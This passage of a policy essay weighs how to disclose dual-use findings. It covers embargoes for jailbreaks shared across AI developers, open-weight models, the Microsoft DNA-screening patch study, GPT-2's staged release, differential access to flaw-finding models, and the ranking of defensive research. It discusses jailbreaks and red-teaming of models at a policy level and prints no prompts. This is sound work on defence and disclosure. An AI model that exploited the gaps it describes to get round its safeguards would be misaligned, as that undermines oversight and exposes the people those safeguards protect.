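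CNAS would give a similar job to the government, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which would also authorise publication. Government bodies don't depend on developers for money, but an intelligence agency may want to keep a useful jailbreak for itself, as it may with a software flaw. The United States already has a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, which opened in July 2026, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Under the order behind it (Federal Register, 2026), its task is to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, which is quite different from judging whether a model's refusals withstand jailbreaks.

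### Flaws shared across companies

Private reporting, a limited embargo and public credit all work for a jailbreak that affects one hosted model, but they become harder to manage when many companies have the flaw. Suppose, hypothetically, that each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of fixing it within the embargo and a 1 per cent chance of leaking it.

| Companies told | All fix it in time | At least one leaks it |
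|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 59% | 5% |
| 12 | 28% | 11% |

If a flaw is reported to twelve companies, at least one model will probably still be vulnerable when the embargo ends. Telling only one company would reduce the risk of a leak but certainly leave the other eleven models vulnerable, so it is usually better to tell them all. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally, partly because a store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. But every company that receives a report keeps its own copy, and carelessness at any one of them could expose the flaw before the embargo ends.

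When some companies have fixed a jailbreak and others have not, a coordinator has to decide whether to publish it. If it publishes, attackers can switch to an unfixed model, but a policy of always waiting would let the slowest company keep the finding secret indefinitely. The best date depends on how capable the unfixed models are. There is little reason to delay for a weak model that answers dangerous questions badly, but a strong reason to delay for one that matches the best models. Software embargoes seldom require this comparison, because attackers usually can't use a flaw in one product to do what a patch to another was meant to prevent.

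### Models that people have already downloaded

Coordinated disclosure works worst for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the files needed to run the model. A developer can train a safer version but can't change or recall the copies people have already downloaded, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to use classifiers with it. An attacker has no reason to install the safer version, so an embargo gives the developer time to improve its next model but doesn't fix the flaw in existing copies. In the formula, *e* is close to zero for those copies.

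Publishing a jailbreak for a downloadable model is still less harmful than publishing an unfixable flaw in a hosted one, because someone with the files can alter the model itself and may not need a jailbreak. kA is therefore effectively high for skilled attackers, and a published prompt mainly helps people who can run a downloaded model but can't change it. Even they may be able to download a copy that someone else has already altered.

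The greater danger may be that a method researchers demonstrate on an open-weight model, because they can study it freely, also works on a more capable hosted model whose developer doesn't know about it. Researchers who test only downloaded models therefore have a reason to warn the developers of hosted models before publishing, even though an embargo can't help the model they tested.

Once a model has been downloaded, defenders have to protect the likely targets instead. CNAS suggests, for example, that if a jailbreak makes cyberattacks easier, the government can help strengthen the systems that attackers will probably choose. The owners of those systems need to know what the model can help an attacker do, but they do not need the jailbreak prompt. Red-teaming helps most before the model files are released, when the developer can still add safeguards or withhold the model.

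## Choices between full publication and secrecy

Researchers can often separate the part of a finding that defenders need from the part that attackers want. For example, they can warn likely targets about a jailbreak without sharing the prompt. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) treats openness as a continuum. A researcher can cut the problematic details, release the work in stages, give it only to people who accept certain terms, or publish a weaker version.

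These choices can change the sign of *B* − *A*. The table applies the earlier formula to one finding, using invented numbers. The expected harm if nobody hears of the finding is 100 units, and each side has a 0.2 chance of having it anyway.

| Release form | cD | e | cA | g | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code at once | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 19.2 | 32.0 | −12.8 |
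| Paper at once, no code | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 12.8 | +3.2 |
| Private notice, then a paper without code after the fix | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 38.4 | 3.2 | +35.2 |
| Nothing | | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this case, publishing everything at once is worse than secrecy, but secrecy denies defenders most of the finding's benefit. A funder cannot judge whether the project helps attackers more than defenders until the researchers say how they will release it. Some projects have no good release option. If nobody can build a defence, every public release may do net harm, and the funder has to ask whether the work is worth doing at all.

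### The four levers

Researchers can vary what they release, to whom, when, and together with which defence.

Researchers can release a warning, an insight, data, code or a finished tool. For master-keyed locks, the warning is that the locks are weak, and the insight is why they are weak. The data might be measurements of one maker's locks, the code a program that works out the master key, and the tool a machine that cuts it. Misuse generally takes less skill with each step along this list, so a researcher who stops early limits what attackers can do. Stopping early also limits defenders, since a locksmith with only the warning cannot test which locks are affected. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a paper without code often prompts somebody else to write the code. This happened with React in a little over a day. However, Righetti and Boulanin note that even experts may struggle to reuse released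 code that nobody has tested or documented.

Researchers can increase defenders' access to a finding more than attackers' by choosing who receives it. Suppose they gave the paper and code in the first row only to trusted defenders, with a 10 per cent chance of a leak. The expected harm added would fall from 32 units to 3.2. The harm prevented would also fall, by an amount that depends on how many useful defenders they left out.

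Delaying publication gives defenders more time to make repairs, but it helps only to the extent that they use that time. This is why software embargoes last weeks or months and end in publication. If a vaccine is ten years away, holding a paper back for 90 days mostly postpones the harm by 90 days.

Researchers can also publish a defence with the finding, such as a patch, a detector or instructions for switching off the weak part, so that repairs take less time after publication. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and release them more freely than their other work. But attackers may learn something from the defence itself, as they do from software patches.

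| Lever | Main factor it changes | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| What is released | Attackers' access | Defenders get fewer details |
| To whom | Defenders' access, separately from attackers' | Somebody has to choose the recipients |
| When | Time available for repair | People outside the circle stay exposed without knowing it |
| With which defence | Repair time still needed after publication | The defence may reveal the weakness |

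### The DNA-screening study

A team led by Microsoft used all four levers on a weakness in the screening of DNA orders. Researchers who want to make a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a company. Many of these companies use screening software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, explains in a Microsoft podcast that this screening is a good place for a safeguard because a biological threat cannot hurt anyone until somebody produces it.

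In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI tools to design thousands of variants of the poison ricin on a computer. They then asked two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whether their screening would recognise the variants. It flagged almost none of them. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, tested 10,000 and watched them pass "like a hot knife through butter", according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

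Horvitz and Wittmann showed their paper privately to a few trusted people, some in government. The Tech reports that at the workshop Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity work at the US National Security Council, told them they probably should not distribute it. So they followed the custom for software flaws that are not yet public. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA makers, biosecurity organisations and others to test the screening tools and write patches, and delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the patches. Wittmann says in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that offering a solution with the finding helps prevent "a knee-jerk reaction" against AI tools that also do a lot of good.

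*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* in October 2025. By then the team had tested about 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins, all on computers, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one screening tool flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants before the fix. After most of the vendors upgraded their software, the tools flagged an average of 72 per cent.

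The first figure comes from one tool and the second is an average across tools, so the difference between them does not measure the improvement. The 72 per cent also appears to include designs that would probably not work as toxins, and missing those does little harm. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the patched tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the designs more likely to keep their function.

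Nobody knows how many of the missed designs would work. Later laboratory experiments with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade patched screening while keeping it functional. The team then gave the four patched tools a harder test. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two did well without further changes and that upgraded versions of the other two improved. The team expects this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools get better.

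The larger gap is at companies that never installed a patch, including those with no screening software to patch. Big Think cites a December 2025 IBBIS map that lists 69 DNA companies as definitely screening their orders and 16 as not screening. More than 600 others have not disclosed their practices, so IBBIS could confirm screening at only about one company in ten.

The study turned out far better for defenders than most pathogen research could, because the weakness was in software. The fix was to update a handful of screening tools, whose makers the team could reach by telephone, rather than to develop a vaccine. Most of the protection came from that private work, before the *Science* paper existed, so the case for publishing depends on whether the paper's added benefits justify its risk. The paper alerted companies that had not been warned privately that they needed to upgrade, let other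 scientists check the work, and gave governments a reason to require screening. The added risk is mainly at companies that screen with old software, since an attacker has nothing to evade at a company that does not screen.

James Diggans of Twist told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins. If he is right, the patches prevent little harm in an ordinary year and the paper adds little, and which is greater depends on rare, capable attackers. Drew Endy of Stanford University warned that attention to software flaws may distract from a greater danger, secret weapons programmes run by states.

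### Tiered access through IBBIS

The team had asked government agencies, biosecurity bodies and policy experts how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the general account in *Science* and gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, which sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they are.

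A researcher who wants the restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and must pass the archive to another trusted organisation if it closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the programme running indefinitely. Horvitz believes that no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed an arrangement like this before.

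Tiered access improves on the choice the biosecurity board faced over the bird flu papers in 2011, when it first recommended leaving out the details. Nobody can use details that are left out, but with tiered access a vetted laboratory can still get the DNA-screening data and test whether the patches work. The drawback is that a scientist who wants to check the result needs permission from a body that worked on it, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper.

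### Botulinum toxin H

An earlier attempt to withhold a biological finding shows why outside checks matter. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They said its genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. According to Lewis and colleagues, the researchers asked to publish without putting the sequence in a public database, where a bad actor could have used it. The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin.

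Withholding the information limited how many laboratories could work on a countermeasure, although it looked responsible. Other laboratories later received strains of the bacterium and, in work published in 2016, contradicted both earlier claims. They found that the toxin was a hybrid with regions resembling two known types, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it.

The sequence was withheld because the toxin supposedly resisted antitoxin, but withholding it made the resistance harder to check. For about three years, health officials had to take seriously a danger that was much smaller than it appeared. Lewis and colleagues advise caution when nobody knows how hazardous a finding is, but they add that information that settles the question is then especially valuable. In this case, the withheld sequence was the information needed to settle it.

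They also think the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, because past weapons programmes had great trouble spreading even very lethal toxins. A terrorist group would have needed considerable skill to turn the sequence into a weapon. Because they see the danger as limited and the need for outside checks as strong, they lean towards at least limited disclosure.

The researchers could have had the sequence checked without publishing it, by giving it and the strain to a few laboratories that test antitoxins and telling the public only that a possible new type existed. The DNA-screening team did something similar, and its partners were the people best placed to find errors and write patches. Paul Keim, a microbiologist whose commentary Lewis and colleagues quote, saw another danger in withholding. He called it unethical to impede rival researchers for personal,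 professional or commercial reasons, and someone who controls the only copy of a dangerous sequence can do that while appearing to act responsibly.

### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full one. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It then released larger versions in steps and published the full model that November. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security.

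OpenAI's delay had a vaguer purpose than a software embargo because no patch could fix the public's tendency to believe fluent text. The delay gave researchers time to study how people might misuse the model and to build detectors, and it let OpenAI watch for misuse of the smaller versions before releasing a larger one. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University students who copied the model, objected to the length of the delay. He told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month.

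The students published their copy in August 2019, six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Once the copy was out, the delay hindered only people who did not know about it or did not trust it. But for the first six months, the delay had kept such a model from everyone who could not train one themselves, which probably included most small-time forgers.

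In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2 so far. Its detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was not very useful to propagandists, or that most misuse went unseen. OpenAI learned that it could release a model in steps and study each one, although a rival could release a similar model before the last step.

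Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model in full, he argued instead that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to guard against misuse. Arguing for openness whether or not a model is dangerous leaves out the question that matters, which is whether researchers with access can actually produce a defence.

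### Early access for defenders

An AI system that can find thousands of software flaws raises the question of access in a new form. If its developer releases it to everyone on the same day, attackers and defenders start searching at the same time. In 2025, policy researchers proposed "differential access", which means deciding who gets a powerful AI system, and on what terms, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

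The proposal sets three levels of access according to a system's risk. For a low-risk system, the developer promotes access by opening it widely and helping important defenders adopt it, for instance with money or early trials. For a medium-risk system, the developer manages access by checking who users are and monitoring what they do. For the most dangerous systems, the developer denies access by default and admits only a few defenders. Others can still benefit without access. For example, a government or developer could use the system to attack a hospital's network with the hospital's consent, then tell the hospital what to repair.

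The level of access depends on both the defender and the system. A developer is supposed to ask whether an organisation can keep the system secure and how much other people rely on that organisation. Denying everyone access is also risky, because attackers may steal the system or use an open model that is nearly as good, while defenders who obey the rules have neither.

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview while withholding it from the general public. The group included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years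 despite careful audits.

Repairs have come more slowly than discoveries. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. That figure doesn't cover fixes Glasswing's corporate members made to their own products, where they have paid staff and control of the code. It suggests that a head start in finding flaws helps volunteers much less than it helps these companies.

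### How long a head start should last

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), presented at the game theory and security conference GameSec, models this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The laboratory moves first by setting a release window, which determines how capable an AI system each side has at each point in time. A defender and an adversary then compete using those systems.

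In the model, the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, not on the level they share. If both get the same system at once, both may have to work harder just to stay level, which the paper calls a Red Queen's race. If the defender gets it first, the defender is ahead for a time, but everyone else goes without the system for longer. The best head start balances the defender's advantage against that delay. The paper describes existing safety frameworks, by contrast, as setting a threshold for releasing or withholding a model without addressing timing.

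A much cruder calculation, with invented numbers, compares the benefit of delay with its harm. Suppose a new system could find 1,000 flaws, and each month of delay does as much harm as 150 repairs do good. Fast defenders fix half the remaining flaws each month, and slow defenders fix a tenth.

| Head start | Fast defenders: fixed | Net gain | Slow defenders: fixed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
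| 1 month | 500 | +350 | 100 | −50 |
| 2 months | 750 | +450 | 190 | −110 |
| 3 months | 875 | +425 | 271 | −179 |

A two-month window is best for fast defenders, because a third month brings only 125 more repairs. For slow defenders, the drawbacks of even a one-month window outweigh its benefits. The laboratory therefore needs to know how quickly defenders make repairs before it chooses a window, because one that suits Microsoft may be useless to a volunteer.

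Two things could shorten the head start that defenders get from early access to a restricted system. A laboratory cannot control when its rivals release their systems, so the head start ends when someone else releases an equally good one. Attackers can also learn from every patch that defenders publish in the meantime, even without access to the restricted system.

### Objections to restricted release

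Restricted findings can leak, and the risk grows with time and with the number of people who have them. A 30-day embargo has to hold for only a month, whereas IBBIS intends to keep its archive indefinitely. If an archive had a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak would be about 10 per cent over ten years and 39 per cent over fifty. The option to declassify helps, because material that has become harmless no longer needs protection. If material stays dangerous, it is better to treat restriction as a long delay than as permanent secrecy, and defenders should use that time to prepare for a leak.

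A second objection is that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Companies may favour customers and partners, and a committee familiar with famous universities may doubt an applicant from a lesser-known one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* calls for transparent and consistent criteria for showing that a user is legitimate. Publishing the criteria makes favouritism easier to spot, but it also lets impostors learn what they need to fake.

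Reviewers can be too cautious as well as unfair. At a National Academies workshop, Diggans described the review of an early report on the DNA-screening work. The reviewers' opinions varied widely with their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious tended to have too much influence, because information is removed until every reviewer is satisfied. This in effect gives each reviewer a veto, which is the opposite error to the unilateralist's curse. It would be better to ask reviewers to estimate how much each detail would help attackers and defenders, and let a majority decide.

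Small defenders are the most likely to be left out of early access. A school or a rural hospital rarely has anyone who could use an advanced hacking model safely, so a developer that selects for competence will pass it over. Supporters of differential access reply that the developer can favour organisations whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies. When Microsoft uses early access to fix Windows, the school benefits even if it does not know the programme exists. But the school still has to install the fix, and attackers can study it from the day Microsoft releases it. Early access for large companies can leave a small organisation worse off for a while if patches arrive faster than it can install them.

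Slow patching limits the benefit of every kind of head start. In the table, a longer head start only increases the loss for slow defenders. If they could fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month instead of a tenth, the benefits of a one- or two-month head start would outweigh the harm. A developer that has already restricted its system may therefore do more good by paying maintainers to write and test patches than by extending the restriction.

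## Counting knowledge spillovers when ranking defensive technologies

A developer that pays maintainers to write patches has less to spend on other defences, and a charity or government with a fixed budget has to choose among many more projects. A ranking framework can help them choose only if it counts attackers' gains as well as defenders'. Existing frameworks each do part of this.

### What existing frameworks count

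*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) compares technologies with one another instead of judging each alone. Its model is climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm from polluting ones if they arrive early enough. The principle works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They offer the approach as a way to generate options for wider consideration. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the idea under a new name.

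The categories of defensive, safety and substitute technology describe how a technology affects risk. A funder who relied only on these categories would speed up both vaccines and flaw-finding programs, regardless of what attackers could learn from the research behind each.

Lewis and colleagues judge pieces of information. They want scientists to anticipate a hazard before starting work, consider how much the result would help good and bad actors, and release it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Besides the rules of thumb described above, such as comparing a weapon to a puzzle and treating uncertainty as a reason for caution, they hold that a finding is highly hazardous only if it adds a significant capacity for harm to what is already widely available. Whether it does depends on who the attackers are, because the same information may be dangerous to give a hostile state but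 useless to a terrorist group.

Lewis and colleagues weigh benefit against harm without putting numbers on either, which is enough when one is clearly larger. But they describe a dilemma about the bird flu experiments that this method can't settle. Wide disclosure helps people who would misuse the findings, while restriction increases the danger from the natural virus, because fewer people know what to watch for. Choosing between the two requires some estimate of how large each danger is.

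RAND's framework comes closer to a scoring system. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) wrote *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* for RAND's own centre for research on biological threats. Before a project is approved, its lead researcher fills in a form about the hazards the project might create, its benefits and ways to reduce the risk. This typically takes less than half an hour. A longer form follows within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint. The researcher repeats both forms before publication, in case the work produced an unexpected hazard.

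On the longer form, the researcher scores the likelihood and impact of misuse, each from 1 to 5. A five-by-five matrix converts the two scores into one of four risk groups, each with a default action.

| Risk group | Default action |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Go ahead, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Go ahead, but share the results only with people who need them |
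| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, for example, is in the intermediate group. The matrix scores only harm. Researchers describe the benefits in words, and the centre's leaders consider them when making the final decision. Two projects with the same scores therefore start with the same default action, even if one could save many thousands of lives and the other very few. The framework also helps leaders decide whether and how a project should go ahead, but not whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

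The matrix's likelihood scale is too coarse for rare catastrophes. Its lowest score covers the two lowest ranges in a standard that American intelligence agencies use, which together run up to 20 per cent. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that a 0.01 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance get the same score, although the second implies a hundred times as much expected harm. They recommend calculating expected value directly for unlikely but severe events. Deliberate pandemics are such events, so the matrix is least reliable for the pathogen research where it is most needed.

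The table summarises the three frameworks.

| Framework | What it judges | Harm | Benefit | Compares projects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbrink and colleagues | Technologies | By category | By category | Yes, across a portfolio |
| Lewis and colleagues | Findings | In words | In words | No |
| Atanda and colleagues | A project's findings | Scored | In words | No |

Two papers on AI could help funders rank defensive technologies. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates the defensive benefit of answering a request separately, and notes that even a request to carry out an attack can have some, since defenders attack their own systems to test them. It is meant for deciding whether a model should answer a single request, but a funder could rate projects the same way. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial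 Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) include the method of release among six factors that decide whether an AI system mostly threatens or protects people. They add that one system may favour attackers in one field and defenders in another, so a single score per system could mislead.

AI safety researchers also worry about a broader spillover, in which work meant to make AI safer makes it more capable in general. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a sheet for researchers to assess this side effect of their own papers. *Safetywashing* (2024) later compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that many of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. These correlations don't measure help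 to attackers, because a more capable model is useful to everyone, but they show that researchers can sometimes measure a spillover they previously only argued about.

### A procedure and three projects

Suppose a funder can support one of three projects that cost the same. The first enhances a pathogen to learn which natural changes to watch for, the second builds an AI tool that finds software flaws, and the third improves air filtration in public buildings. Ignoring any help to attackers, suppose they prevent 12, 10 and 8 units of expected harm (the numbers are invented). A unit can be any fixed amount, such as a hundred deaths, but it must be the same for all three. The funder therefore has to decide how many stolen medical records are as bad as one death, and should state that judgement openly because the ranking may depend on it.

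The funder should score each project separately for each way its results could be released. The flaw-finding tool could be released to everyone at once, or first to the people who maintain important software. The pathogen team might publish in full, or give the details only to vetted laboratories.

For each combination, the funder estimates the help to defenders and the help to attackers separately. A single verdict of "good on balance" hides disagreements, since two reviewers may reach it for incompatible reasons. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a suitable measure for attackers: the advantage that a determined user gains from an AI model over the documents, search engines and software already available. The help to defenders should be measured against the same baseline, or the project will get credit for things they already knew. Both estimates matter for the flaw-finding tool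 because, as *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) points out, a system that automatically tests for weaknesses lets defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. For example, the tool might prevent 10 units of harm and add 5 if everyone gets it at once, but prevent 9 and add 2 if defenders get it first.

These estimates should include what other people will build on the results. Perhaps 2 of the 5 units come from better tools that outsiders will build from the published design. Leaving out this follow-on work favours general methods, which do little harm themselves but make many later projects easier. It also means that each paper in a series can pass on its own, as could happen with the bird flu studies. Follow-on work can help defenders too, so the funder has to count its effects for both attackers and defenders.

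Accidents need a separate entry. If the pathogen project's expected harm from accidents is 3 units, the funder should subtract that when deciding whether to pay for the work, but not when deciding how to release the results. The figures below leave accidents out, so they overstate the pathogen project's value.

The funder should also compare each project with a safer route to the same defence. *Insidious Insights* (Sandbrink, Alley and colleagues, 2022) does this for gene therapy, which often uses modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. Some ways of improving these viruses could also help someone make a dangerous one, so the paper recommends prioritising research with less potential for misuse, such as delivery methods that do not use viruses. These methods have been less efficient, so choosing them means giving up some medical benefit.

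Most projects look less beneficial when compared with their best alternative than with doing nothing. In the example, suppose that experiments on single proteins could prevent 7 units of harm and add 1, for a net gain of 6. The pathogen project would then prevent only 5 more units of harm than these safer experiments.

The help to attackers may also be so uncertain that nobody knows whether a project does net good. Suppose that publishing the pathogen results in full has a 90 per cent chance of adding 2 units of harm and a 10 per cent chance of adding 180. The average added harm is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 180, or 19.8. Restricting the details reduces the benefit to 5. It also reduces the added harm to 1 or 51, with the same probabilities, for an average of 6.

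| Project and release form | Harm prevented | Average harm added | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filtration, open | 8 | 0 | +8 |
| Flaw-finding tool, defenders first | 9 | 2 | +7 |
| Flaw-finding tool, open | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Pathogen enhancement, restricted | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Pathogen enhancement, open | 12 | 19.8 | −7.8 |

Counting the spillover reverses the order. Filtration moves from last to first, and the pathogen project moves from first to last. Even with the better of its two release forms, the pathogen project is worse than funding nothing. If the funder could afford two projects and ranked them by direct benefit, it would choose the pathogen project and the tool. If both teams then published openly, they would produce a net loss of 2.8 units. Funding filtration and a staged release of the tool would produce a gain of 15 units.

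This review has to come before the work starts, when the funder can still keep the net at zero by not funding it. Once the results exist, somebody has to keep them from leaking. If the pathogen team kept everything secret and there was a 10 per cent chance of a full leak, the expected loss would still be 0.78 units, with no benefit unless the secret got out. RAND's first form comes early enough, but its longer form, with the scores, may come after a short project has produced its main result.

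Supporters of the pathogen project could reply that the team may learn while doing the work how dangerous the findings are, and can then publish only if they are mild. The argument has some force. If the team always judged correctly, and the severe findings it kept secret had a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the project's expected net would rise to about +7.3, slightly ahead of the tool but still behind filtration.

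But the danger depends partly on who would use the findings, which the experiment doesn't show. The team would also have to give up its most dramatic paper if it withheld publication. A funder should therefore count the option to withhold only if the team can say in advance what result would make it do so, and someone else can enforce that promise.

### Expected value, vetoes and uncertain signs

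The ranking above uses averages. If it used the median, or middle, outcome, open publication of the pathogen results would add only 2 units of harm, and the project would return to first place with a net of 10. Someone could defend the median as the more realistic forecast because the project turns out well nine times out of ten.

The median is the wrong measure because it ignores how bad the severe case is. It would still be 2 if that case added 180,000 units of harm rather than 180. A funder who relied on the median would expect ten similar projects to prevent 100 units of harm, but on average the ten together would add 78. If the outcomes were independent, there would be a 65 per cent chance of at least one severe case among the ten.

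Very small probabilities of enormous harm can dominate an average. An opponent of a project could imagine a catastrophe that causes a million units of harm, give it a 1 in 50,000 chance, and add 20 units of expected harm. No past record could prove the figure wrong. Supporters can add expected benefit in the same way by imagining a natural pandemic that the research might prevent. A partial remedy is to count a harm or benefit only if someone can describe, step by step, how it would happen, and to hold both sides to the same standard.

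Some people would instead veto any project that could cause harm above some threshold, however large its benefits. Similarly, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends spreading dual-use technology widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could be catastrophic. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a reason for treating the worst harms differently. People can learn from most failures, but society cannot tolerate even one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, because there would be no recovering from it.

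A funder with a numerical veto still needs averages. Suppose the funder refuses any release with more than a 1 per cent chance of adding more than 100 units of harm. The rule bars open publication of the pathogen results but allows restricted release, where the worst case is 51 units, even though the net is −1. It would also reject a project that prevented 60 units and had a 2 per cent chance of adding 120, although that project's expected net is +57.6. A veto also needs some minimum probability, because otherwise it would bar nearly all of biology, and scorers can evade that threshold by estimating 0.9 per cent instead of 1.1.

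A veto on a category of work, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, is harder to evade. The US policy of July 2026 is largely a veto of this kind. But such a veto treats all the work in a category alike, and people still argue about what the category includes.

Minimax regret is a different rule that doesn't use probabilities. It calculates how much worse each choice would be than the best available one in each possible situation, then picks the choice whose largest shortfall is smallest. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses it to divide computing power between AI safety and other research, and includes cases in which safety research also speeds up AI capabilities. In the three-project example, the two possible situations are that the pathogen findings turn out to be mild or severe.

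| Choice | Shortfall if mild | Shortfall if severe | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filtration | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Flaw-finding tool, defenders first | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Pathogen enhancement, restricted | 6 | 54 | 54 |
| Pathogen enhancement, open | 0 | 176 | 176 |

Filtration also ranks first under minimax regret, which doesn't require agreement on the 10 per cent chance of the severe case. But the ranking would be the same if that chance were one in a billion, which would be a poor reason to reject a good project. Minimax regret is therefore most useful as a check. When it agrees with the averages, as it does here, a dispute over the exact probability matters less.

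A third possibility is to flag a project that could do either net good or net harm instead of ranking it. The open pathogen project has a 90 per cent chance of doing good but does harm on average. A funder who sees only the net figure of −7.8 can't tell that the project would probably do good, and may miss a chance to find out whether it would. If a preliminary study could reliably show whether the findings would be mild or severe, the funder could choose the pathogen project if they were mild and filtration if they were severe. This would raise the expected gain from 8 units to 9.8, so the study would be worth up to 1.8 units, provided that it did not itself reveal the dangerous part.

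Flagged projects need a decision deadline and a default outcome if reviewers miss it, or reviewers will use the flag to avoid deciding. The default should be not to start, since a funder can still approve an experiment later but can't undo it once it's done.

The best approach is probably to rank projects by expected value, flag those whose expected value could be positive or negative under reasonable estimates, and keep a veto for a few well-defined kinds of work that could kill people on a very large scale. The veto is justified mainly because people estimate the chances of rare catastrophes badly and often have a stake in the answer. If the estimates were trustworthy, ranking by expected value would already reject the projects that a veto should catch.

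### Objections to scoring

Many scientists will object that the numbers are invented. Nobody knows that the chance of severe misuse is 10 per cent, and a table with decimals can make a guess look like a measurement. Fields with far more data have a similar problem. Security teams use several systems to decide which software flaws to fix first. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that nobody had shown with data whether these systems agree about a real operational network, so it compares four of them on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers struck in 2015. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* finds that AI companies use such different tests of how much their models help attackers that nobody can compare the results.

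Even a funder who refuses to use numbers implicitly guesses how likely misuse is when choosing between projects. Writing the guess down lets other people test how much the ranking depends on it. In the example, the pathogen project overtakes filtration only if the chance of severe misuse is below about 1.1 per cent, so reviewers who put it at 3, 10 or 30 per cent can all rank filtration above the pathogen project. The order of filtration and the tool is much less certain. If a staged release of the tool added less than 1 unit of harm instead of 2, the tool would come first, so the funder should treat the two as roughly equal. Reporting ranges and break-even points would show which parts of a ranking are reliable.

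Funders can also check some forecasts. They can later find out whether attackers used a published software tool and how quickly defenders installed the fixes, and then give more weight to reviewers who predicted well. Estimates for deliberate pandemics will remain guesses because there is nothing to count.

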